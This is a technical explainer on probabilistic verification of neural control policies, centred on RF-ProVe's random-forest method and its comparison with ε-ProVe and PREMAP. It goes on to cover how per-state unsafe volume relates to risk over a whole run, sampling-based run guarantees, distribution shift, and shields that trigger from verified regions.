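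With more inputs, it takes many more boxes to follow a border, as the earlier count showed, and a better rule for placing cuts can't change that. Marzari and colleagues report that on Dubins rejoin, which has eight inputs, ε-ProVe had returned 4,929 boxes when it ran into memory problems, while RF-ProVe reached higher coverage with 136.

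## Compact representations and how RF-ProVe builds them

A description of a set is compact if it takes little data to write down. In the RF-ProVe paper, published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Marzari and colleagues look for the fewest regions that reach a target coverage with limited impurity. Without those two conditions, a single box would always be the best answer. It could be a tiny box inside the set, with almost no coverage, or the whole domain, with a lot of impurity.

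A count of regions still leaves out how many numbers each region takes and whether the regions overlap.

### One triangle or nine boxes

The toy policy with c = 1.8 is unsafe on a triangle in the corner of the square. One polytope, the square cut by the line x1 + x2 = 1.8, describes this triangle exactly. A single box inside the triangle covers at most half of it. With k boxes, the best arrangement is a staircase with equal steps, which covers k/(k + 1) of the triangle. Covering 75% therefore takes three boxes, and covering 90% takes nine. The polytope takes seven numbers to describe (four for the square and three for the line), while the nine boxes take 36.

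Polytopes aren't always so compact. Each region that PREMAP returns is a box cut by one plane per output inequality. With d inputs and K inequalities, the format that Zhang and colleagues use takes up to 2d + K(d + 1) numbers, while a plain box takes 2d. That is 13 numbers against 8 on Cartpole, and 70 against 16 on Dubins rejoin. Marzari and colleagues count a PREMAP region and a box as one each, on the grounds that all the methods in their comparison return boxes, but only ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe do.

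Boxes fit slanted sets much worse as the number of inputs grows. If the toy policy had d inputs and were unsafe when their sum exceeded d − 0.2, one plane would still describe the unsafe set exactly. The table gives the share of this set that the best single cube covers with no impurity and with 0.5% impurity.

| Inputs | Coverage with no impurity | Coverage with 0.5% impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
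| 4 | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 0.24% | 2.2% |

The permitted impurity barely enlarges the cube when there are two inputs, but makes it nine times as large when there are eight. The corner that sticks out of the set contains very little of the cube's volume, yet a sound method has to shrink the cube until the whole corner is inside. This is one way a small permitted error can shorten a description, and the effect grows with the number of inputs.

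Overlap can also shorten a description. Three overlapping boxes cover as much of the toy policy's safe set as 15 boxes from a single tree. Overlap isn't a problem when a program only needs to check whether an input lies in some region, but it complicates calculating the violation rate, because the volumes of overlapping regions don't add up to the volume of their union. PREMAP keeps its regions disjoint, so Zhang and colleagues can add up the regions' volumes. RF-ProVe removes a box only if another box contains all of it, so the remaining boxes can still partly overlap.

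### How RF-ProVe works

A decision tree divides the domain into boxes by repeated cuts, as ε-ProVe's search does, and the final boxes are called leaves. A random forest is a collection of such trees, each grown on a different random resample of the data. The trees normally vote on the label of a new input. RF-ProVe skips the vote because the inputs on which most trees agree usually don't form a single box, whereas each leaf of a tree is already a box.

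Call an input positive if it belongs to the set that the user wants to describe, and negative otherwise. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the domain and run the network on each to label it positive or negative.
2. Grow the forest, with at most five cuts between the whole domain and any leaf. If a part has a share p of positive samples, its Gini index is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when all its samples have the same label. Each cut minimises the average index of the two new parts, weighted by their number of samples.
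3. Take one tree and collect the leaves whose samples are all positive.
4. Accept a leaf immediately if it contains at least n training samples. Otherwise, draw n new inputs from it and accept it only if they are all positive.
5. Remove any box that lies wholly inside another, and estimate the coverage of the rest on a new random sample. Stop if it has reached the target. If not, return to step 3 with the next tree.

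Marzari and colleagues use R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so n is 1,379, as in the earlier examples. They chose 20,000 training samples by experiment and found that larger samples brought diminishing returns.

On the toy policy with c = 1.8, the Gini index puts the first four cuts at about x1 = 0.87, x2 = 0.86, x2 = 0.905 and x1 = 0.886, leaving a corner box that covers 54% of the unsafe triangle. Just under 0.4% of the box's area is on the safe side of the line. About 217 of the 20,000 training samples land in the box, and a little over 40% of the time they are all unsafe, so the leaf looks pure. When that happens, the 1,379 new draws almost always include a safe input, so RF-ProVe rejects the box even though it meets the 0.5% limit.

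ε-ProVe would cut this box again and test the pieces. RF-ProVe throws it away and waits for another tree to produce a better box in the same place. The trees differ because each grows on its own resample and randomises its cuts.

### Many shallow trees

A tree with a depth of five has at most 32 leaves, of which at most 16 can be pure and positive, because a cut that produced two such leaves would have been unnecessary. A limit of 32,000 candidate boxes therefore allows 2,000 trees of depth five, or 500 of depth seven. Marzari and colleagues prefer many shallow trees to a few deep ones, because a deep tree tends to overfit its sample.

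Shallow trees also keep each box simple. A box of depth five has at most five conditions, such as "x3 is below 0.4", so on a policy with eight inputs it leaves at least three unrestricted. Such boxes suit sets that depend mainly on a few inputs. They can't work for the eight-input version of the toy policy, because its unsafe set restricts every input and any box that leaves three inputs free consists almost entirely of safe points.

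Rare sets are also hard because they give the trees few unsafe samples to learn from. At c = 1.8, about 400 of the 20,000 training samples are unsafe, but at c = 1.95 only about 25 are. ε-ProVe can focus on a small set because it draws a full new sample every time it cuts a region. An engineer could help RF-ProVe by drawing extra training samples near known violations. The purity guarantee would still hold as long as every box then had to pass a test on new, uniform draws.

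### Comparison on four tasks

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret, PREMAP and ε-ProVe. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% for Cartpole and LunarLander. The sets contain inputs for which the policy chooses a particular action, such as "fire main engine", rather than failures.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Impurity | Time |
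|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
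| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The VCAS rows are averages over the nine networks. The RF-ProVe results are averages over three runs with different random seeds, and the paper doesn't report the spread. Results for the exact method appear only for VCAS because that method can't handle the larger networks.

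RF-ProVe returned the fewest regions on the three control tasks and tied with PREMAP on VCAS. Its lead over PREMAP grows if each region counts by the numbers it takes. The 15 PREMAP regions for VCAS take up to 720 numbers, against 120 for the 15 boxes. On Dubins rejoin, 1,002 regions against 136 is a factor of seven, but up to about 70,000 numbers against 2,176 is a factor of 32. (Some PREMAP planes don't cut their box and could be left out.)

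ε-ProVe took less than half as long as RF-ProVe on Cartpole and about a fifth as long on LunarLander, although Marzari and colleagues write that RF-ProVe needs less time across all tasks. ε-ProVe is the better choice for a user who only wants fast coverage on those two tasks.

In the 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues reprint the coverage, impurity and times but leave out the region counts. They also say that both probabilistic methods give up soundness "in exchange for compact, informative representations". The counts support this only for RF-ProVe. ε-ProVe returned more regions than PREMAP on every task, so giving up soundness isn't enough to make a description compact.

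Since ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe permit the same impurity, the difference must come from how they search. ε-ProVe keeps cutting near the border, up to 18 times in its original experiments, and keeps every small box that passes. RF-ProVe stops after five cuts, discards the boxes that fail, and can choose from hundreds of different partitions of the domain.

### How fair the comparison is to PREMAP

On Dubins rejoin, PREMAP probably stopped because it reached a preset iteration limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,000 iterations in their own experiments. Each iteration replaces one region with two, so 1,000 iterations would give almost exactly the 1,002 regions in the table. PREMAP reached a 75% target on the same input region with 677 polytopes in about ten minutes. It might also reach 90% if it ran longer, but with even more regions. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of iterations needed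 on this task rises steeply as the target approaches full coverage.

The number of polytopes also depends on the size of the input region the user asks about. When Zhang and colleagues let the wingman's vertical position vary by 0.1 in either direction, 211 polytopes covered 75% of the set. When they let it vary by 0.3, the same coverage took the full 677.

The comparison doesn't include PREMAP2, although the RF-ProVe paper cites it. Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 is at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks. On LunarLander, RF-ProVe was less than 1.5 times as fast as PREMAP, so PREMAP2 would probably be faster than RF-ProVe there. On Dubins rejoin, RF-ProVe took 66 seconds and covered 90.1% of the set, while PREMAP took 656 seconds and covered 78.7%, so RF-ProVe's advantage there looks more likely to hold against PREMAP2.

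### More inputs

The largest task in the table has eight inputs. An appendix to the RF-ProVe paper reports tests on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs. Coverage stayed above 75% and impurity below 5%, while the number of boxes grew roughly logarithmically with the number of inputs.

These tests used a much looser limit, with 200 draws per box and a permitted impurity of 5%, ten times that of the main experiments. The appendix doesn't describe the shape of the synthetic sets, which probably matters more than the number of inputs. A set that depends on only three of 30 inputs is still easy to describe with boxes, but a slanted corner that depends on all 30 would be practically impossible to describe that way.

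The enumeration tools currently return only boxes, according to lmarza in *ProbVerNet*, the code repository that the paper links to. Marzari and colleagues chose boxes because sets built from slanted planes take more computation and are often harder to interpret, but they name richer shapes as future work.

### What resampling contributes

To measure the effect of step 4, Marzari and colleagues also ran RF-ProVe without it, accepting every leaf that looked pure.

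| Task | Version | Boxes | Coverage | Impurity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | without resampling | 19 | 75.5% | 0.39% | 2.6 s |
| Cartpole | with resampling | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | without resampling | 190 | 76.3% | 3.54% | 20 s |
| LunarLander | with resampling | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | without resampling | 308 | 90.3% | 3.43% | 39 s |
| Dubins rejoin | with resampling | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

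On the two tasks with eight inputs, resampling cut impurity by a factor of more than ten. A leaf with few samples can easily look pure when it isn't. If a tenth of a leaf is negative, 20 training samples in it will all be positive 12% of the time. With 1,379 new draws, such a leaf has practically no chance of passing.

Resampling also reduced the number of boxes, probably because small leaves are the ones most often impure. Without the resampling test, RF-ProVe keeps all of these small leaves, and each adds a box that covers little. With the test, it needs more trees to reach the same coverage but ends up with fewer, larger boxes. The additional trees would also explain much of the extra time.

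Resampling made little difference on Cartpole. Impurity was already below the limit, and the number of boxes rose slightly. Marzari and colleagues claim the improvement of more than an order of magnitude on all tasks, but their table doesn't support this for Cartpole.

### Gaps in the purity guarantee

The paper's main theorem is that the boxes RF-ProVe returns cover at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the positive set, and that at most a fraction 1 − R of their combined volume is negative. The expression for coverage is the same as in the theorem for ε-ProVe. Comparing the proof with the algorithm shows that the two don't quite match, in ways the paper doesn't discuss.

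One gap is the shortcut in step 4, which accepts some leaves using the same samples that shaped them. In an unfavourable case, the tree pushes all five sides of a box outwards until each meets a negative sample. Each push can take in negative volume that no sample hit, on average 1/20,000 of the domain. For a box with 1,379 training samples, there is then about an 18% probability that more than 0.5% of the box is negative, whereas the theorem assumes a probability of 0.1%.

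Real trees rarely place all five sides so tightly, and most leaves don't qualify for the shortcut. A tree with 32 leaves averages 625 samples per leaf. Testing every leaf on new draws fixes the problem. At most 14 leaves per tree can contain 1,379 of the 20,000 samples, so the fix adds fewer than 20,000 runs of the network per tree.

The other gap comes from overlap. Each accepted box may be up to 0.5% negative. The proof treats the sum of the boxes' volumes as the volume of their union, which is correct only if the boxes are disjoint. If two boxes of volume 1 share half their volume, and each has its permitted 0.005 of negative volume outside the shared half, their union has a volume of 1.5 and contains 0.01 of negative volume, which is 0.67%.

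The excess can be much larger. An eight-dimensional box has 16 faces. If 16 boxes share a core and each adds a thin negative slice to a different face of that core, every box can meet the 0.5% limit while 7.4% of their union is negative.

The errors in overlapping boxes tend to fall in different places. Another tree could produce the mirror image of the toy box from the earlier example by swapping x1 and x2. The two boxes share 84% of their area, but their safe slivers lie outside the shared part, so their union is about 0.65% safe, while each box alone is just under 0.4% safe.

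In the experiments, the measured impurity never exceeded 0.3%, so neither gap pushed the results over the limit. But 0.3% is higher than expected from the test alone. If every level of impurity were equally likely beforehand, a box that passed 1,379 draws would be only 0.07% negative on average. The difference probably arises because both RF-ProVe and ε-ProVe propose many boxes that extend slightly across the border, and some of them pass. Overlap probably isn't the main reason, because the boxes that ε-ProVe returns never overlap and were about as impure on the control tasks.

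### Why the coverage figures rest on sampling

The coverage claim requires so many training samples that every grid cell with sides of length ξ is likely to contain n of them. With d inputs, that means more than n/ξ^d samples. Marzari and colleagues set ξ = 2^(−D), where D is the depth of the trees, so a depth of five gives ξ = 1/32. For the four inputs of Cartpole, the theorem then requires

1,379 × 32⁴ ≈ 1.4 billion samples,

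and for the eight inputs of Dubins rejoin about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. The experiments used 20,000.

More samples wouldn't be enough, because the proof also assumes that the leaf around each such cell is pure. Isolating a cell with sides of 1/32 takes five halvings for each input, or 20 cuts with four inputs, but the trees stop after five cuts. Trees deep enough for the proof could return a huge number of small boxes, so the representation would no longer be compact. Even if every premise held, the guaranteed coverage at this resolution would be at most 77% with four inputs and 60% with eight.

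The reported coverage of 90.1% on Dubins rejoin is therefore an estimate from 10,000 random samples. RF-ProVe repeats the estimate after each tree and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target, so the final estimate is slightly more likely to be too high.

Drawing one new random sample of inputs from the domain after the search has stopped, and running the network on them, would repair both claims. The fraction of positive inputs that lie in at least one box estimates the coverage. If 90.1% of 10,000 positive inputs do, the true coverage is at least 89% with 99.9% confidence. The fraction of inputs inside the boxes that are negative estimates the impurity of the union, with overlap already taken into account. If 60 of 20,000 such inputs are negative, which matches the measured 0.3%, the true impurity is below 0.45% with the same confidence. These bounds apply to the whole list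 of boxes, so they don't need a correction for the number of boxes, and they hold for any shape of set and any number of inputs.

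## What a small unsafe remainder means over a whole run

Suppose an engineer knows, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of a region's volume is unsafe. The risk over a whole run can be far higher or lower than 0.5%, because the policy makes hundreds of decisions per run and its own actions largely determine which states it reaches.

### The argument for relaxing soundness

The case for accepting an unsafe remainder has four premises:

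1. Computing the unsafe set exactly is intractable.
2. Sound approximations take too long, or return more fragments than anyone can use.
3. The error of a probabilistic method is small and has a known limit.
4. A small unsafe volume means a small risk in operation.

The evidence so far supports the first three premises fairly well, but the fourth is weak. Worst-case hardness doesn't make every policy hard to verify, and sound tools are getting faster, though they still struggle with eight inputs. Tests on fresh samples close most of the gaps in the third premise.

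He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that developers of machines that act in the physical world should prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold, and then keep lowering the threshold. They write that despite decades of progress, nobody can prove that a self-driving car will never crash. Developers rely instead on simulation tests, which prove nothing and can seriously underestimate the danger. The paper cites limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and for self-driving cars a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

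Their measure of risk is an average over scenarios:

residual risk = E[f(x)].

Here x is a scenario, meaning a whole sequence of events, and f(x) is 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The average weights each scenario by how likely it is, given how the machine and its surroundings behave. The sample-size formula still applies, with scenarios in place of inputs. At 99.9% confidence, meeting the robot threshold takes about 69,000 failure-free scenarios, the car threshold about 14 million, and the aircraft threshold about 6.9 billion flight hours.

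Direct sampling is impractical for such rare failures, as He and colleagues accept. Part of their answer is to prove that one set of scenarios is safe and sample only outside it. If the proof covers 99% of the scenarios the robot meets, a 1% failure rate among the rest keeps the total failure rate at 10⁻⁴. Sampling 688 of the remaining scenarios without a failure is enough to support the 1% figure.

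This is a good argument against demanding certainty everywhere, but it doesn't support the fourth premise, because it is about risk measured by probability rather than volume. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues suggest estimating the "size or probability mass" of unsafe regions to judge the remaining risk, as if the two were interchangeable, but they can differ enormously.

### Volume and visits

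In Dubins rejoin, a box with 0.5% of the volume of the input space can span about half the range of every input. All the states a policy visits could lie in such a box, so the policy could act unsafely in every one of them without violating the guarantee. The unsafe part could also lie where the policy never goes.

The effect of a small unsafe remainder over a whole run depends heavily on the environment. The toy policy with c = 1.8, for example, wrongly accelerates on 2% of the square. Suppose that at each step the car's closeness x1 rises by 1% of its speed x2, and that braking lowers its speed by 0.02. Outside the unsafe triangle the policy brakes, and the speed falls by more than the closeness grows, so x1 + x2 never rises. A car that starts outside the triangle therefore never enters it.

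On ice, braking reduces the speed by only 0.002 per step. The sum now rises while the car is fast, and about 9% of all starting points lie in the triangle or lead into it. Inside the triangle, the policy accelerates, so x1 and x2 both grow and the car stays there until it hits the obstacle. The network and its 2% violation rate are the same on both roads.

The volume of the unsafe remainder matters even less when somebody is trying to cause a failure. An attacker who can alter the sensor readings needs only one unsafe input within reach, and can look for it with the same search that finds counterexamples. He et al. therefore treat anything that reacts to the machine, such as a person trying to defeat its safety measures, as an adversarial variable, and evaluate the risk in the worst case that laws and knowledge of the domain allow.

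### From one step to two hundred

Even if a policy did visit states evenly, a small remainder would add up. If each of 200 steps draws an independent, uniform state from a region that is 0.5% unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Bringing this down to 1% requires an unsafe share of at most 0.005%. Showing that with 99.9% confidence takes about 137,000 draws per region instead of 1,379. For networks this small, the extra draws take a fraction of a second, so accumulation alone would be easy to fix.

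Steps in a real run depend on each other. Suppose that 0.5% of a policy's steps are unsafe, which averages one per run of 200 steps. If the unsafe steps fill entire runs, only 0.5% of runs contain any. If each run has exactly one, 100% of runs are affected. The share of runs with an unsafe step can therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%.

An unsafe action need not cause harm, which is one defence of the fourth premise. A driver who touches the wrong pedal for a moment usually recovers. If an accident requires three unsafe actions in a row, and each step independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, about one run in 40,000 would have an accident. But the toy car's steps aren't independent, because after one mistake it is still in the triangle and makes the same mistake again.

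The toy car supports the reply in another way. On the dry road, a car that brakes from speed x2 moves about 0.25·x2² closer to the obstacle before it stops, so it hits the obstacle if x1 + 0.25·x2² exceeds 1. Every point in the triangle meets that condition, so cars that start there would crash even if they braked. The policy's mistakes there add no crashes, although they make the impact worse.

A sound proof about each step may not show that a whole run is safe. Suppose a developer repairs the policy so that it brakes everywhere on the square, and a sound verifier proves that it does. By the same calculation, the car still crashes from about 8% of the starting points on the dry road and about 58% on ice. The proof is correct that the policy always brakes, but from these points the car doesn't have enough distance to stop.

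The other reply is that an engineer can run the policy and test the states it visits instead of sampling uniformly. The sample should use only one state per run so that the draws are independent. But if the engineer has to simulate a whole run anyway, it makes more sense to record whether that whole run was safe.

### Sound bounds over a few steps

Some methods bound the failure probability of whole runs without sampling error. Bacci and Parker present one such algorithm, MOSAIC, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes a deterministic policy, a known, deterministic model of the environment, and a list of possible faults with their probabilities. In the experiments, the fault is a "sticky" action, which the machine carries out twice with probability 0.2.

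1. MOSAIC covers the possible starting states with boxes.
2. It splits each box, by sound branch and bound, into parts on which the policy takes a single action.
3. For each part and each possible fault, it uses interval arithmetic to find a box that contains every possible next state.
4. It repeats this from the new boxes until it reaches the time horizon. A box that contains even one failure state counts as a failure.
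5. It then works backwards. Each part's failure probability is the average over the faults, weighted by their probabilities, and each box takes the highest value among its parts.
6. It splits starting boxes whose bound is too high and repeats the calculation for the pieces.

Suppose one part of a box leads to failure if the next action sticks, and another part only if the next two both stick. The first part has a failure probability of 0.2 and the second 0.04, so the upper bound for the whole box is the larger value, 0.2. If the environment model is right, no starting state in the box can have a higher failure probability.

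Bacci and Parker reached a horizon of seven steps on both of their tasks. A pendulum with two state variables needed about 225,000 abstract states and 50 minutes, and Cartpole needed about 75,000 states and 30 minutes. The failure bound was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region. But seven steps is very short, because training episodes for the same policies could last 1,000 steps.

Many trained policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) models these policies with interval Markov decision processes, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If a policy brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 across a box of states, and only braking avoids a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability for that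 box is 0.3. The method still needs a known environment model, and it again gives a sound upper bound over a fixed horizon. It can also group states into octagons or other polytopes instead of boxes. To save time, it can merge a new group of states into an earlier one that contains it, which may loosen the bound.

| Task | Steps | Groups of states | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
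| Bouncing ball, few starting states | 20 | boxes, merged | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | boxes, merged | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | boxes, not merged | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | octagons, merged | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, not merged | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | boxes, not merged | 0.057 | 69 min |

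In the bouncing ball task, failure means that the ball stops bouncing. With many starting states, merged boxes give a bound of 0.63, but octagons prove that the ball never stops within 20 steps. A high bound can therefore come entirely from the way the method groups states.

The horizons in the table are mostly the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, and bounds for short horizons become weaker when extended to longer runs. If every cruise control run that survived seven steps returned to one of the starting states, the bound of 0.031 would apply to each stretch of seven steps. After 29 stretches, or 203 steps, the combined bound would be 0.60.

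Policies can be verified over longer horizons when there are few enough discrete states. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) build a model of every state the policy can reach and use it to calculate the failure probability. For an agent that shares a grid with two moving obstacles, they found a collision probability of 0.84 within 100 steps. The model had 15,625 states and took 22 minutes. The policy network can be any size because the method only runs the network, but each additional obstacle multiplies the number of states. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend a method that groups states by the conditions they satisfy, so that it can also verify probabilities.

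### Sampling whole runs

All of these methods need a model of the environment. *RAVE*, a paper on verifying realistic reinforcement learning systems, objects that the true transition function may be unknown. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) requires only a simulator that returns a cost at every step. A run counts as safe if its total cost, with later steps discounted, stays within a chosen limit. The horizon is the length of the simulated runs, so it can be much longer than seven steps.

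PAS draws N independent runs of a fixed policy and sets aside the k runs that exceed the cost limit. It then searches for a barrier region, a part of the state space that contains the starting states and runs don't leave. The region is the set of states where a linear function w·s + b is at least zero, and gradient descent adjusts w and b. With confidence 1 − β, a new run within the region stays within the cost limit with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε depends on N, k and β.

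The underlying technique, scenario optimization, replaces a condition on all possible runs with the same condition on the sampled ones. Because it also uses the sample to fit something, it needs more draws than a plain test. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) uses it to correct a learned safe set by adjusting one number, with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. That takes 75,683 samples, which matches the standard bound for d fitted numbers,

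N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

with d = 1. A plain test without fitting would take about 36,800. A linear barrier for Cartpole has five numbers to fit, four weights and an offset. At ε = 0.5% and β = 0.1%, the bound then gives about 4,760 runs if none are set aside, compared with 1,379 for a plain test.

The bound assumes a convex optimization problem. In PAS, moving the barrier changes which states count towards the cost, and this can make the problem non-convex. An engineer can avoid the issue by testing the finished region on new runs.

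*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a barrier in its final test. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn results on held-out cases into a guarantee for new ones without assuming a particular distribution. The test draws N independent starting states from the distribution expected in deployment and runs the controller from each one until the run ends. It records the smallest safety margin in each run and counts the k runs where that margin is zero or below. By the paper's theorem, the probability that a new run is safe follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1.

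A fixed controller has a fixed probability of a safe run, so the theorem is best used as a confidence bound. The lower tail of this Beta distribution gives the standard binomial bound. With no failures, the bound reduces to the sample-size formula, so 1,379 safe runs give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of runs are safe. With 10 failures in 10,000 runs, the failure probability is below about 0.24% at the same confidence.

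A per-run failure rate already covers every step of the run, but the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs. A fleet that makes 200 independent runs a day at a failure rate of 0.5% has a 63% chance of at least one failure each day. The rate is also an average over starting states, so a controller that always fails from 0.2% of them can still pass a test of that rate. MOSAIC's bound for a box of starting states, by contrast, holds for every state in the box.

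Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, are more pessimistic about what can be shown from samples. They argue that when a system's dynamics and disturbances are both unknown, the usual guarantees over a finite or infinite horizon are generally infeasible, so they certify a single step. Chaining such certificates gives a weaker guarantee the longer the run, just as with the 0.5% per step.

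### When the policy or the environment changes

A claim about volume depends only on the network and the region, so it stays true when the road freezes, but a claim based on sampled runs may not. On the dry road, no toy car that starts outside the triangle ever enters it, however many runs an engineer samples. On ice, cars from some of the same starting points do enter it.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, build on PAS with two barriers, one stricter than the other. They retrain the policy on states between the two, where its safety is in doubt. Their guarantee assumes that the runs sampled in training represent those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but much recent work on such guarantees is about what happens when it fails.

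*SPoRt* (2025) points out that retraining a policy changes the distribution of its runs, so a guarantee for one version doesn't carry over directly to the next. For stochastic policies, limiting the size of the update preserves part of the guarantee. If no action's probability rises by more than 1% in relative terms, a given run of 200 steps becomes at most 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 times as likely, and a failure bound of 0.5% rises to 3.7%. For a deterministic policy, changing the action in a single state can redirect every run that passes through that state.

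The safest course after retraining a policy is to test it again. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) adds the counterexamples from a failed test to the training scenarios, optimizes the policy again and restarts verification from scratch. The guarantee applies only to the final policy that passes. A strict calculation would also divide δ by the number of attempts, just as it divides δ by the number of regions when there are several.

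Sometimes deployment itself causes the change. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) study controllers that rely on a bound on the error in a learned system model, obtained from runs under an earlier controller. The new controller uses the bound to choose different actions, which lead to states where the model may be less accurate, so the guarantee no longer holds. They therefore update the controller in stages and limit how much the model error can grow at each stage. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a similar effect in traffic, where other agents change their behaviour in response to a more cautious vehicle.

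The environment can also change for unrelated reasons, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that guarantees for the training distribution may then fail. One remedy is to allow in advance for a limited change, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does by enlarging its prediction sets to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. In the simplest version, if no event's probability rises by more than one percentage point, a failure bound of 0.5% becomes 1.5%. The engineer still has to justify the chosen distance, and can't do so with samples from before the change.

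He and colleagues add two terms to the measured failure rate and its sampling error, one for the difference between the simulated and real machine, and one for the difference between the simulated and real environment. At low thresholds, these terms can be larger than the risk itself. If the simulator misstates the probability of some class of accidents by 0.1 percentage points, that error alone is ten times the robot threshold of 10⁻⁴, and more simulated runs won't reduce it. Adding a shield to a tested policy changes which states the system visits, so the engineer has to sample new runs with the shield in place.

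## Using the regions for safe recovery

A program can use a list of regions to trigger a safety mechanism while the policy is running. Before each action, it checks whether the current state lies in a flagged region. If so, it hands control to a shield, which checks the policy's action and replaces it if necessary, or to a simpler fallback such as braking. Otherwise, the system takes the policy's action.

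The lookup takes little compute if the list is short. Checking one box takes at most two comparisons per input. Checking all 136 boxes that RF-ProVe returned on Dubins rejoin takes at most 2,176 comparisons, while one run of the policy network takes about 70,000 multiplications.

The fallback also has to work from the states where it takes over. The regions mark where the policy picks a wrong action, and by then it may be too late to recover. The toy car, for example, can no longer stop in time once it enters the unsafe triangle, so a fallback that starts there can only soften the impact.

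### When to trigger the fallback

The regions that a verifier returns as unsafe under-approximate the unsafe set, so if the fallback runs only inside them, the policy keeps control in the remaining unsafe states. At the coverage targets of the RF-ProVe experiments, that would leave 10% to 25% of an unsafe set without a fallback. Soundness doesn't close this gap, since PREMAP's sound regions for Dubins rejoin left out 21.3% of the set. The 0.3% impurity of the probabilistic tools is harmless by comparison, because it only makes the fallback run in a few states where the policy was right.

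The alternative is to run the fallback everywhere outside the regions identified as safe. Incomplete coverage then causes needless interventions instead of missed violations. Impurity becomes the dangerous error, because the policy keeps control at any unsafe inputs inside those regions.

The next table compares three triggers for the toy policy with c = 1.8, which is unsafe on 2% of the square. The boxes come from halving down to a resolution of 1/64.

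| Where the fallback runs | Share of the square | Share of the unsafe triangle missed | Needless interventions, as a share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the unsafe boxes | 1.6% | 19% | none |
| everywhere outside the safe boxes | 2.2% | none | 0.2% |
| inside one box drawn around all unsafe and undecided pieces | 4.1% | none | 2.1% |

The missing 19% is also in the worst place, a strip along the triangle's slanted border. A car that drifts into the triangle on ice has to cross that border, and it will usually start accelerating in the strip before the fallback takes over.

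An outer bound on the unsafe set would also be a good trigger for recovery. If the preimage for Dubins rejoin were an unsafe set, about a fifth of the volume flagged by PREMAP2's outer bound would be safe.

### Sampling first and proving afterwards

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, run a shield only outside regions that a formal verifier has proved safe. They build the shield from rules in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the agent never collides". A synthesis program treats the rules as a game against the environment and computes a strategy that satisfies them whatever the environment does. The shield then checks every action against the rules, which is slow, so switching it off where the policy doesn't need it can save a lot of time.

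The method has five steps.

1. ε-ProVe samples the input domain and splits it into regions that it labels safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, checks every region labelled safe. If it finds a violation, the whole region becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones.
4. A solver encodes the merged regions as a logical formula and simplifies it.
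5. The synthesis program builds the shield. At runtime, it acts only when the current state lies in one of the merged regions.

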